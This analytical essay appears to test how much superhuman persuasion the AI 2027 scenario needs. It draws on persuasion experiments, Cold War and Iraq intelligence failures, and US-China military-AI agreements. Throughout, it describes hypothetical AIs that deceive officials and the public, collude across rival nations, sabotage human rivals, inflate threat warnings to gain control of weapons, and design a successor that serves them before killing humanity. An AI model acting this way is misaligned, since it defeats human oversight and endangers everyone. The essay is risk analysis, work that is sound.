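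The experiment doesn't show that these models are good at coercion, because the executive was fictional and nobody had to decide whether to give in. Agent-5 would also have to keep any coercion secret permanently, which would depend more on its technical control of the records than on its social skill.

### A CEO with Agent-5's help

Alex Kastner has the same AI do more in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In this scenario, the AIs have the goals their developer gives them, but nobody can confidently check those goals, and OpenBrain's CEO is power-hungry. In August 2027 he has a copy of Agent-3 secretly train the company's AIs to be loyal to him. The project's members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a CEO becomes dictator with AI's help, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over.

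In late 2028, Agent-5 gives everyone advice on speeches, appearance and what to post online. It gives the CEO and his allies better advice and subtly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also adjusts social media to favor stories about him. One of his associates wins the presidency, and the CEO gradually replaces the new president's advisers with his own people until he holds the real power.

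An earlier draft of Kastner's story had a military coup. Kastner dropped it after deciding that a superintelligence able to defeat the human military with robots could probably manage something less heavy-handed. According to a footnote, a coup might bring a lot of unnecessary turmoil and resistance even with a superintelligence. Agent-5 reasons in much the same way in December in AI 2027, so in both stories the AI chooses persuasion out of caution, although it has other means.

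Kastner's version includes a clearer example of AI persuasion than anything in AI 2027's December chapter. When members of the Oversight Committee consider seizing more power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by pointing out the risks and exaggerating them. A human lobbyist could probably do the same, since plotting against the President really is risky. Agent-5 is less successful with rival CEOs, who demand an audit and remain suspicious after it finds nothing. Agent-5 doesn't have to convince them, because the government attributes their doubts to envy, and some of them are envious.

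A reader objected that such subtle nudges wouldn't accomplish much unless the AI was wildly superhuman at politics. The reader guessed that the nudges could multiply the odds of a CEO takeover by ten at most, and added that TikTok probably couldn't have put a strongly pro-China candidate in power by adjusting its feed. Another commenter replied that top human skill would be enough because Agent-5 is a collective of millions. The commenter argued that a million robots with expert fighting skills could probably beat the US Army, though a single robot would have to be astonishing to do so. Kastner tentatively agreed that an AI with top human political skill, excellent information about everyone and coordinated influence over them would have a good chance.

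Kastner's plot requires more persuasive skill than AI 2027 does, since top human skill is well above a typical lobbyist's. The reader's factor of ten helps to explain why the plot needs more. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a CEO's one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming dictator to only about 1%, but it raises the chance that an evenly divided official follows Agent-5's advice from 50% to 91%. AI 2027 is closer to the second case, because in December 2027 Agent-5 mostly asks people for things they were already inclined to give.

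## How a hostile public comes to accept AI

Officials get Agent-5 in December 2027, but the public doesn't get it until mid-2028 and starts out much less friendly. OpenBrain's net approval (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove) is −35% in July 2027 and nearly −40% by August. Yet by the end of 2028 most people are content with AI in both endings, including the one where the AI is plotting against them.

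The public stays hostile early in the scenario even as people become familiar with AI. By July they are using Agent-3-mini, the cheaper public version of Agent-3, for work and for fun, and one in ten Americans, mostly young people, considers an AI "a close friend." OpenBrain's approval rating still falls, presumably because people can enjoy a chatbot while fearing that its maker will take their jobs. So at this point in the story, a good product and pleasant conversation are not enough to win public support.

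### From anger to acceptance

In the race ending, the public mood changes quickly. The memo about Agent-4 leaks in October 2027, and the public is furious. AI 2027 describes "incredible optimism" by the holidays, with a booming economy, less partisan politics and new apps on every phone. Ordinary people still can't talk to Agent-5 and have only the software and smaller AIs it designed, so it can't have charmed them directly.

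In the scenario, the public gets access to Agent-5 after a safety case shows, correctly according to a footnote, that it would always refuse malicious requests. People lose their jobs, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that workers are "happy to be replaced." Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, politicians become unusually generous to those who have lost out, and new medicines arrive every week.

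The public stays angry for longer in the slowdown ending. The President and OpenBrain's CEO announce that they are taking safety very seriously, which doesn't placate the public, and Congress sends some payments to displaced workers. In March 2028 most people want AI to stop, but OpenBrain's net approval has recovered to about −20%, which the scenario doesn't explain. The Vice President, who is trailing badly in the presidential race, takes credit for keeping OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence.

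In May, the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 but isn't told that it has instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. Two months later, the United States and China agree on a peace treaty, and Americans start to feel optimistic for the first time in years. By September the Vice President leads by five points, and in November he wins easily.

| Date | Ending | Public mood | What people have by then |
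|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2027 | Both | Net approval of −35%, falling toward −40% | A very useful chatbot |
| December 2027 | Race | "Incredible optimism" | A boom and new apps, but no access to Agent-5 |
| March 2028 | Slowdown | Net approval of about −20%; most want AI to stop | A few payments for displaced workers |
| May 2028 | Slowdown | No figure | A superhuman chatbot with secret instructions |
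| Mid-2028 | Race | "Happy to be replaced" | Generous support, new medicines and Agent-5 |
| July 2028 | Slowdown | Optimistic for the first time in years | A peace treaty |
| October 2028 | Slowdown | "Happy to be replaced" | Generous support and new medicines |

Both endings of AI 2027 use the same sentence, apart from the name of the AI, to say that people are happy to be replaced. The public is as content with an AI that will help to wipe it out as with one that means it well, so public approval is no evidence that an AI is safe. Both endings attribute this contentment to good management of the economy rather than to anything the AI said to people.

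### What prosperity can explain

The scenario offers no evidence that people would be happy to lose their jobs if a government handled it well. Research on money and political support partly backs the idea.

In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), the economists Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito studied a program in Uruguay that gave poor households a monthly payment for about two and a half years. A cutoff score determined which families qualified, so the economists could compare those just above and just below it. Those who received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the effect outlasted the payments.

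If the same share of Americans switched from disapproving of OpenBrain to approving, its net approval would rise by 22 to 26 points, because each switch removes a critic and adds a supporter. Net approval would go from −40% to about −16%, so OpenBrain would still be unpopular. The payments in AI 2027 are far more generous than Uruguay's, but people might thank the politicians who send them rather than the company whose AI took their jobs.

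Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) is closer to the American case. Voters in US presidential elections punished the party in power more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs. The backlash was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Such aid can therefore reduce anger about lost jobs, which is much less than making people happy to lose them.

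*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) used German survey data and found that lost income accounted for only a small part of the unhappiness. A basic income would not make up for the rest. But *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with life when they retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to work any more. If AI replaced nearly everyone, the shame of being out of work might disappear too. This makes "happy to be replaced" more believable in 2029, when almost everyone is obsolete, than in mid-2028.

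The speed of the change is harder to believe. In the scenario, the country goes from fury to optimism in about two months, before most people could have felt much benefit. Prosperity doesn't reliably make people grateful within weeks, or at all. In 2022, American unemployment was close to a fifty-year low, but prices were rising quickly and President Biden's approval stayed around 40%. If the race ending needs extra persuasion anywhere in this part of the story, it is probably to explain this rapid shift, and the persuasion would have to come through politicians and the media.

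Real American opinion looks much like the scenario's starting point. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In the November 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Money could resolve the complaints about jobs and electricity bills, but probably not those about children's use of chatbots.

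Dislike of AI may also be weaker than it looks. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the news site Transformer, concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An opinion that rarely changes a vote may be fairly easy to reverse, even without a persuasive AI.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something very similar to the secretly instructed version of Safer-4. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

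One group's chatbot had confidential instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was told to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

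Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on that question could be zero. A broader measure based on three questions showed a small shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot many openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it few, but their views moved no further.

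If 1% of the public in AI 2027 switched from disapproval to approval, OpenBrain's net approval would rise from −20% to −18%. This probably underestimates Safer-4's effect, because it is far more capable than the models in the experiment and its developers could train it to persuade instead of just adding an instruction. AI would also come up often in conversation, since it is on everybody's mind in the scenario's 2028. Real conversations with chatbots are rarely political, and only about 0.7% of those on the researchers' service during the experiment concerned the 2026 midterms.

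An earlier test on the same service comes closer to the fictional instructions, because it concerned a technology that many people distrust. Some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, while others used a balanced one. The researchers paid both groups to discuss the subject, so it didn't have to come up by chance. The chatbot that defended social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable by nine weeks.

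An effect that fades this quickly would have to be renewed constantly to matter in November, six months after the release. Safer-4 could renew it, since people would keep using it, but it would also have to avoid annoying them. Velez and colleagues found that users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

Secrecy probably helps the fictional instructions work. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive, while only labeling the text as AI-generated does little. If somebody leaked the instructions in the summer of 2028, the Vice President's town halls would be much harder.

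But the slowdown ending doesn't depend on the instructions working. Nobody in the story notices them having any effect, and the optimism arrives with the treaty. Real peace agreements have had this kind of effect. President Carter's Gallup approval rating rose by more than ten points after the Camp David accords of September 1978, although it had dropped below 30% by the following summer. A treaty signed four months before an election could plausibly help a candidate win it.

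Safer-4 is also aligned, so in this case people are using AI persuasion on other people. That is disturbing for democracy, but it isn't a step in an AI takeover.

### Long talks with the critics

The race ending relies more openly on conversation to explain how critics are won over. By mid-2028, people mock AI safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Some of the researchers admit they were wrong. Even those who remain suspicious often "mellow out" after long talks with Agent-5, which is "so darn lovable and wise."

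The best evidence on such talks comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

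The human persuaders included the top performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
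| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's effect was about 50% larger than the debaters' effect before they were coached. The AI converted 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. This is superhuman persuasion in the ordinary sense, at least in text, and the models that achieved it are much weaker than Agent-5.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation partner was. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants could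 hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

This matters for the substitution test, which leaves Agent-5's speed and knowledge unchanged. If most of its advantage comes from speed, an Agent-5 with only a lobbyist's charm would be less likable, but it could still out-argue most critics and would be nearly as hard to answer.

Unlike the participants in the experiments, the critics in AI 2027 know the subject well and have argued about it for years. Knowledge gave participants only a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

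By the time the critics mellow out, people have already stopped listening to them. A footnote gives a sample argument between a critic and a believer. The critic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that some of their assumptions seem subtly flawed. The believer replies that the cases are pretty convincing, that nothing bad has happened, and that the critic is grasping at straws. Both speakers are human, and the believer's best argument is the AI's clean record. If Agent-5 were less charming, there would be more angry critics, but people would probably still ignore them.

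### Trust over months and years

The public in AI 2027 comes to trust an AI and keeps trusting it for two years, which goes beyond changing its mind about a policy. No experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people to trust an AI for that long.

Velez and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot and how they felt about AI. Eight weeks of covert argument had no detectable effect on either, but the chatbot's arguments were about basic income and weren't aimed at improving its own reputation. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the 21-point shift lasted.

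An incidental result of the study may be more relevant. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before the chatbot made any covert argument about basic income. People used it to plan trips, check facts and look up economic data. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else may have caused the rise, but the rise is consistent with people coming to trust a tool by finding it useful.

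Persuasion tends to wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, but neither effect was detectable when participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later.

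Changes in some views may last longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found lasting shifts in how people judged moral dilemmas, which the participants were largely unaware of. Agent-5 can also talk to the same person every day, while these experiments mostly tested one conversation. The effects of daily conversations might add up, or people might stop listening, and it isn't yet clear from the evidence which would happen.

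Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were unrelated. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act. But a takeover mainly requires the public to do nothing, which should be easier to achieve than getting people to donate. The race ending never mentions the November 2028 presidential election, so nobody in it has to win votes for AI.

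Benefits are much more effective than arguments at sustaining acceptance, because payments arrive every month while the effect of a conversation fades. By 2029 in the race ending, people live on a luxurious basic income, and each week without treachery makes them more confident. Their confidence is reasonable given the evidence they have, but it is also what a patient, hostile AI would want them to feel.

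### Buterin's case for AI defenders

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everybody else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He applies this objection to biological weapons, hacking and persuasion. He sees a danger that an AI could convince enough people that they don't need defenses and that anyone who builds them is a criminal, but he thinks this is "far from a slam-dunk."

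He proposes two protections. One is a more fragmented internet, in which no single source can reach everyone. The other is a personal AI that runs on someone's own device, is loyal to that person, and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumors is an early example. People facing a superhuman persuader would then have a slightly less capable AI on their side. He admits that equipping everyone in time would be very difficult. But protecting politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough, and many of them already consult several AIs.

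Daniel Kokotajlo linked to the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and replied underneath. He pointed out that in the race ending "humanity never figures out how to make AIs loyal to anyone," so nobody can supply the loyal defender. Academics or small companies might work out how to do this in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and OpenBrain and Agent-5 might sabotage them through regulation and distractions. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that it would run into this problem.

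Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. But at least one of their AIs would still have to be aligned, and he expects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months. He also agrees with Buterin that slower progress would leave more time to build defenses.

In a comment on the same page, Abram Demski argues that Buterin has overlooked who would build the defenses. In AI 2027 the best AIs are all allied with one another, so they could fail to build defenses against themselves, or build poor ones. More companies might not help much, because they would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

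Demski's objection is strong against defenses that only a superintelligence could invent, but weaker against simple ones. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that people read before talking to a persuasive AI, and it gave them some protection. People can write such a warning without a superintelligence, though nobody knows how well it would work against Agent-5.

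Kokotajlo's answer also sets a higher standard of loyalty than a defending AI may need to meet. Agent-3 isn't aligned, but it isn't plotting with anyone, and it caught Agent-4. An older AI like that could check claims for people in 2028. But it tends to flatter its users, so someone who adored Agent-5 and asked Agent-3 about it would probably hear that Agent-5 was wonderful.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back defenses. OpenBrain's employees could ask it for the 50 most promising ideas and compare them with a list from human experts. A great idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that this would lead to anything, because employees would disagree about whether the AI was evil or merely had different priorities, just as the public disagrees about OpenAI's choices today. Lukas Finnveden answered that pressure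 from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted the point, but said he was imagining leaders who already trusted Agent-5 and only a few worried junior employees.

A personal defender would face the same difficulty with the public. It could expose false claims and hidden instructions, so it would be quite useful against the secretly instructed version of Safer-4. But most of what wins people over in the race ending is true. The income is real, the medicines work, and Agent-5 would refuse to help terrorists. An honest defender would have to confirm this, so it could help only if people also asked whose side Agent-5 was on.

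## How the military, the treaty and the last expansion win approval

At the start of 2028 in the race ending, most senior officials trust Agent-5, but it has little physical power. Humans still run the factories and hold the nuclear weapons, and they could probably switch it off if they tried. Over the next two years, they give it weapons, an industrial base and finally the land they live on.

### The warning about Chinese weapons

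In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build terrifying drones, robots and hypersonic missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises American weapons that can counter these weapons. Senior commanders are uneasy about letting weapons act without waiting for a person's decision, but they speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces anyway. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

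By then Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have agreed to support each other against the humans. AI 2027 doesn't say whether they coordinate their warnings or whether the warnings are true at first. Either way, each side's response to its warning soon makes the other side's warning true.

Suppose each country has 100 armed drones and would otherwise keep that number. Each AI tells its government that the rival will have 200 within a year, so each government expands its fleet to 220 to have 10% more than its rival. When American spies count the Chinese drones, they find more than Agent-5 predicted, so its warning seems accurate, even slightly understated, and the generals will be more willing to believe the next one.

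The weapons add to the fear. One of the AI Futures Project's examples is a fleet of undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once. American commanders might think of the fleet as protection, but Chinese commanders would see it as a threat to the submarines they need for striking back, and so as preparation for an American first strike. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one country does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival arms too.

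An Agent-5 no more persuasive than a typical lobbyist could start this spiral, because it would still win every wargame and could still build what it promised. Defense contractors have sold weapons for decades by describing what the enemy might have.

### Two threats that people inflated by themselves

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap". US intelligence thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and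 25 launchers, when the real number was about four.

The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets built up in turn, and by about 1970, a decade later than warned, they had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. The American buildup was probably one of the reasons.

The second case is the US intelligence estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminum tubes were meant for enriching uranium. Congress authorized war in October. After the invasion, inspectors found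 no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

Nobody in either case needed superhuman eloquence. Frightened governments lean toward higher estimates of a threat because an official who underestimates it may be responsible for a catastrophe, while one who overestimates it usually just wastes money. The AI Futures Project's claim about the typical lobbyist seems quite likely to be right here, at least for the fear of China.

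But in both cases, people outside the group making the claim could check it. Satellites corrected the missile estimates, and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence how weak his country's missile force was. The claims about Iraq had dissenters, who were right but lost the argument. In AI 2027, one AI supplies the American analysis, and another AI, secretly working with it, supplies the Chinese analysis. A Chinese informant like Penkovsky would not expose the deception, because he would sincerely report that his country was arming as fast as it could out of fear of America.

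Suppose a general thinks there is a 30% chance that China is preparing a first strike. She then gets a report that is four times as likely to appear if China is preparing one as if it isn't, which should raise her estimate to 63%. A second, independent report of the same quality should raise it to 87%. But if the AIs behind the two reports are working together, the second may add no evidence. And if Agent-5 would have given its warning whatever China was doing, the first adds none either, and her estimate should still be 30%. She has no way of knowing this. The deception relies on the AIs coordinating rather than on their being persuasive, and neither Khrushchev nor Curveball could have arranged it.

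American commanders in the historical cases also gave up less control than the generals do in 2028. The missile gap got them more weapons, and the Iraq estimate helped lead to a war, but they stayed in command of both.

### Why commanders might give up control

The speed of combat gives commanders a reason to hand control to AI, whatever Agent-5 tells them. Scholars in China and the United States have suggested that AI could make combat too fast for people to follow, according to a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". A side whose drones have to wait for a human will probably lose to one whose drones don't.

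Militaries have already traded human control for speed in a few places. When CNAS (2022) discussed the subject, nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but some shipboard defense systems did not. A missile flying just above the water leaves a crew only seconds to react, so navies adopted automatic guns without any AI persuading them to.

Automating an entire military is a much bigger step than automating those guns, and officers know what they would be giving up. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. A commander who remembers Petrov has a good reason to keep people in the loop, and in 2028 Agent-5 has to overcome that reason as well as vague discomfort.

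In the slowdown ending, the American AI is honest, but the President still decides to race, both countries build robot armies, and the arms race pushes them to trust their AIs with more and more. This suggests that an American military could entrust a great deal to AI even without a scheming adviser. The comparison is imperfect because China's AI is misaligned in both endings. The same people also wrote both, so it mostly shows how strong they think the pressure from the race would be.

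### What the two governments have promised

Real policy puts only minor obstacles in the way of this step. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It didn't require a person to approve each shot, and it let a senior official waive the special review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, such as the one Agent-5 warns of.

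The clearest promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging Xi and President Trump to work out how to implement and verify that agreement, and to bring in other nuclear powers.

Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. None of the eight items mentions human control of weapons.

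The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI.) He also said that SI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions," as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The first rule is much stricter because it covers every military decision. It is unclear from AsiaOne's report which rule the presidents meant, because the report relies on Bessent's description and quotes no written text of the agreement.

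Even the stricter version requires little, because a general who reads Agent-5's briefing and signs Agent-5's plan is "involved". Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that American and Chinese experts had been working on a shared glossary of AI terms but hadn't finished it. The Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase the Americans didn't use.

Neither government wants to fall behind. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, said in a May interview that he wanted guardrails and also wanted to "maintain an advantage," which he called a "competing tension" (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). In the scenario, Agent-5's warning resolves that tension in favor of the advantage. Agent-5 only has to report that China has abandoned human control, without arguing that such control is a bad idea. The report would be hard to disprove because a drone that waits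 for human approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight.

The incident channel might be more useful than the promise. American and Chinese experts who want stronger safeguards worry that an AI could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In AI 2027, such a channel would also let the two militaries compare what their AIs had told them. If two generals discovered that they had received the same warning about each other, they might wonder why. But they would have to talk without their AI advisers, which few officials do by 2028.

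### The special economic zones

To arm faster, both countries set up special economic zones in which AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs come for the high pay and shares in the business, and Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, but they use most of their capacity to expand.

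Special economic zones are probably the easiest approval for a lobbyist to win. Governments have offered them for much smaller rewards, and China made Shenzhen one of its first in 1980. Alexander says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the zones could be in a random desert, so at first the AIs would be asking for land few people want.

Refusing would mean slower growth. Alexander imagines that full automation brings growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation 25%. If two equal economies grew at those rates, the faster one would be about 73% larger after three years, and in an arms race much of that extra output could go to weapons. In the slowdown ending, both countries create the same zones even though the American AI is aligned.

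The speed of the buildup is more doubtful than its approval. During the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government first asked for it. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligences would convert industry about five times as fast as that war effort. Alexander says he is skeptical of that pace. A slower buildup would give neighbors, unions and courts more time to object, and people more time to notice that the new factories were mostly making more factories.

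By late 2029 the zones are full, and other countries agree to host new ones because the early investors are now trillionaires. AI 2027 calls this "not a hard sell," which makes sense given those returns.

### A treaty between two AIs

By 2029, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. They also have better missile interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept. The two AIs then propose to end this arms race by jointly designing a new AI, Consensus-1, whose goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. Each country would replace its old AI with Consensus-1 under international monitoring.

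The treaty appears to be a very good deal for both governments. Arms treaties often fail because each side expects the other to cheat, and this one makes cheating dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's example, a country that breaks the treaty when Consensus-1 runs 30% of its infrastructure would have to fight that 30% and all of its rival's infrastructure at the same time. Hiding a few datacenters would also be risky, because once Consensus-1 ran most of the country's chips, it would be bound to hunt for the hidden ones. Neither government has to trust the other, and each gets rid of a superintelligence that it believes is aimed at it.

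The deception is in the design of Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs that built it. Both countries really do install it, and inspectors can confirm this, but they can't check its goals. The AI Futures Project says that an AI loyal to a treaty would be easy to build once somebody knew how to align a superintelligence to anything. In the race ending, only the AIs know how to do that, so the humans have to rely on the AIs' assurances about Consensus-1.

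Each government thinks it is protected against this, because its own AI helps with the design and should object to anything that favors the other country. If each AI honestly looked for flaws and missed one in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss a given flaw only one time in a hundred. But if both AIs want the flaw there, they will leave it in every time.

Lie detectors wouldn't expose the plan either, although AI might make them reliable. Alexander observes that officials could deceive a President about the real plan and then send him to be tested. In 2029 the American and Chinese leaders could both truthfully swear that they meant to honor the treaty.

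A competent human diplomat could probably persuade two frightened governments to accept these terms, but the slowdown ending gives some reason for doubt. In December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats discuss several ways to slow down but agree on none. Their engineers think the technical checks would work, but the politicians aren't convinced, and neither country wants to look as if it is giving in. Seven months later, the governments accept a treaty much like the one in the race ending, after their AIs make "a compelling case" that they can verify it. The AIs seem to have convinced politicians whom human experts could not, as one would expect if superhuman persuasion mattered.

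By then, however, the arms race had worsened, the public wanted a deal, and the AIs were offering a new kind of enforcement, not just a better argument for the old kind. The American AI also told the White House about the entire bargain, including the secret part, so an honest account was enough to win over the American side.

AI 2027 also leaves out the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on nuclear testing that President Clinton had signed. A President could try to avoid a vote by calling the deal an executive agreement, but replacing every advanced chip in the country would be hard to do quietly. Extra persuasive skill may help more with Senate approval than with any other approval after 2027. But Agent-5 also has influence that doesn't depend on such skill, since by 2029 many senators have been relying on its advice for more than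 a year.

### Permission in 2030

After the treaty, Consensus-1 has no rival. By late 2029, according to AI 2027, everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they turned on it. Most people wouldn't resist, because the political institutions are "too thoroughly captured." Leaders and managers continue in their roles, but only as a charade.

By early 2030 the robots have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 wants to expand into the places where people live. AI 2027 says this would have met resistance earlier, partly because the robot economy pollutes. Now Consensus-1 "has little trouble getting permission" because trillions of dollars are at stake and it controls government and media.

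A government's consent in 2030 makes no difference to the outcome, because its army runs on Consensus-1 and it would have no other force to back up a refusal. The AI would get its land however poorly it argued. This approval therefore passes the substitution test, but only trivially, and it doesn't support the claim that a lobbyist's skill would have been enough in 2027 or 2028, when officials could still refuse.

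Consensus-1 probably asks for permission because it has little to lose by asking. It values certain success over speed, and a request that officials are sure to grant keeps people calm while the AI builds. It expands around people for about three months, then releases the biological weapons in the middle of the year.

The robots also seem to run out of space too soon. The AI Futures Project describes growth about 30 times as fast as today's, which means doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, an industry that made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 would build fewer than 30 million more by the end of February 2030, far fewer than the more than a billion cars already in the world. Factories, mines and solar farms take up much more space than robots do, and growth might accelerate further, but the Sahara alone is nearly as large as the United States. A government that still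 had some power could have offered Consensus-1 more desert, but nobody in the story suggests this.

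## Why Chinese leaders trust DeepCent-2 and disbelieve Safer-4

In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 deceives China's leaders about its goals, and they believe it over Safer-4, which tells them the truth about DeepCent-2 through American diplomats. By June 2028, both AIs are far more persuasive than any human, so the difference in how the leaders respond must come largely from something other than persuasive skill.

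The first big step toward Chinese leaders' trust in their AI is a human mistake, made under pressure months before DeepCent-2 appears. In January, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, has the same problem. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it wants a quick fix that doesn't reduce performance much. Hundreds of experts on each side of the Pacific claim to have one. The Communist Party "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders DeepCent to use such a method, and the company picks one that looks promising to everyone present. The AI Futures Project adds in a footnote that for years it has been easy to find at least one expert who will call almost anything safe.

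### The summit in June

At the June summit, Safer-4 advises some American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese connect to DeepCent-2 on laptops. The Americans say that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and they can prove it if China gives them access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse.

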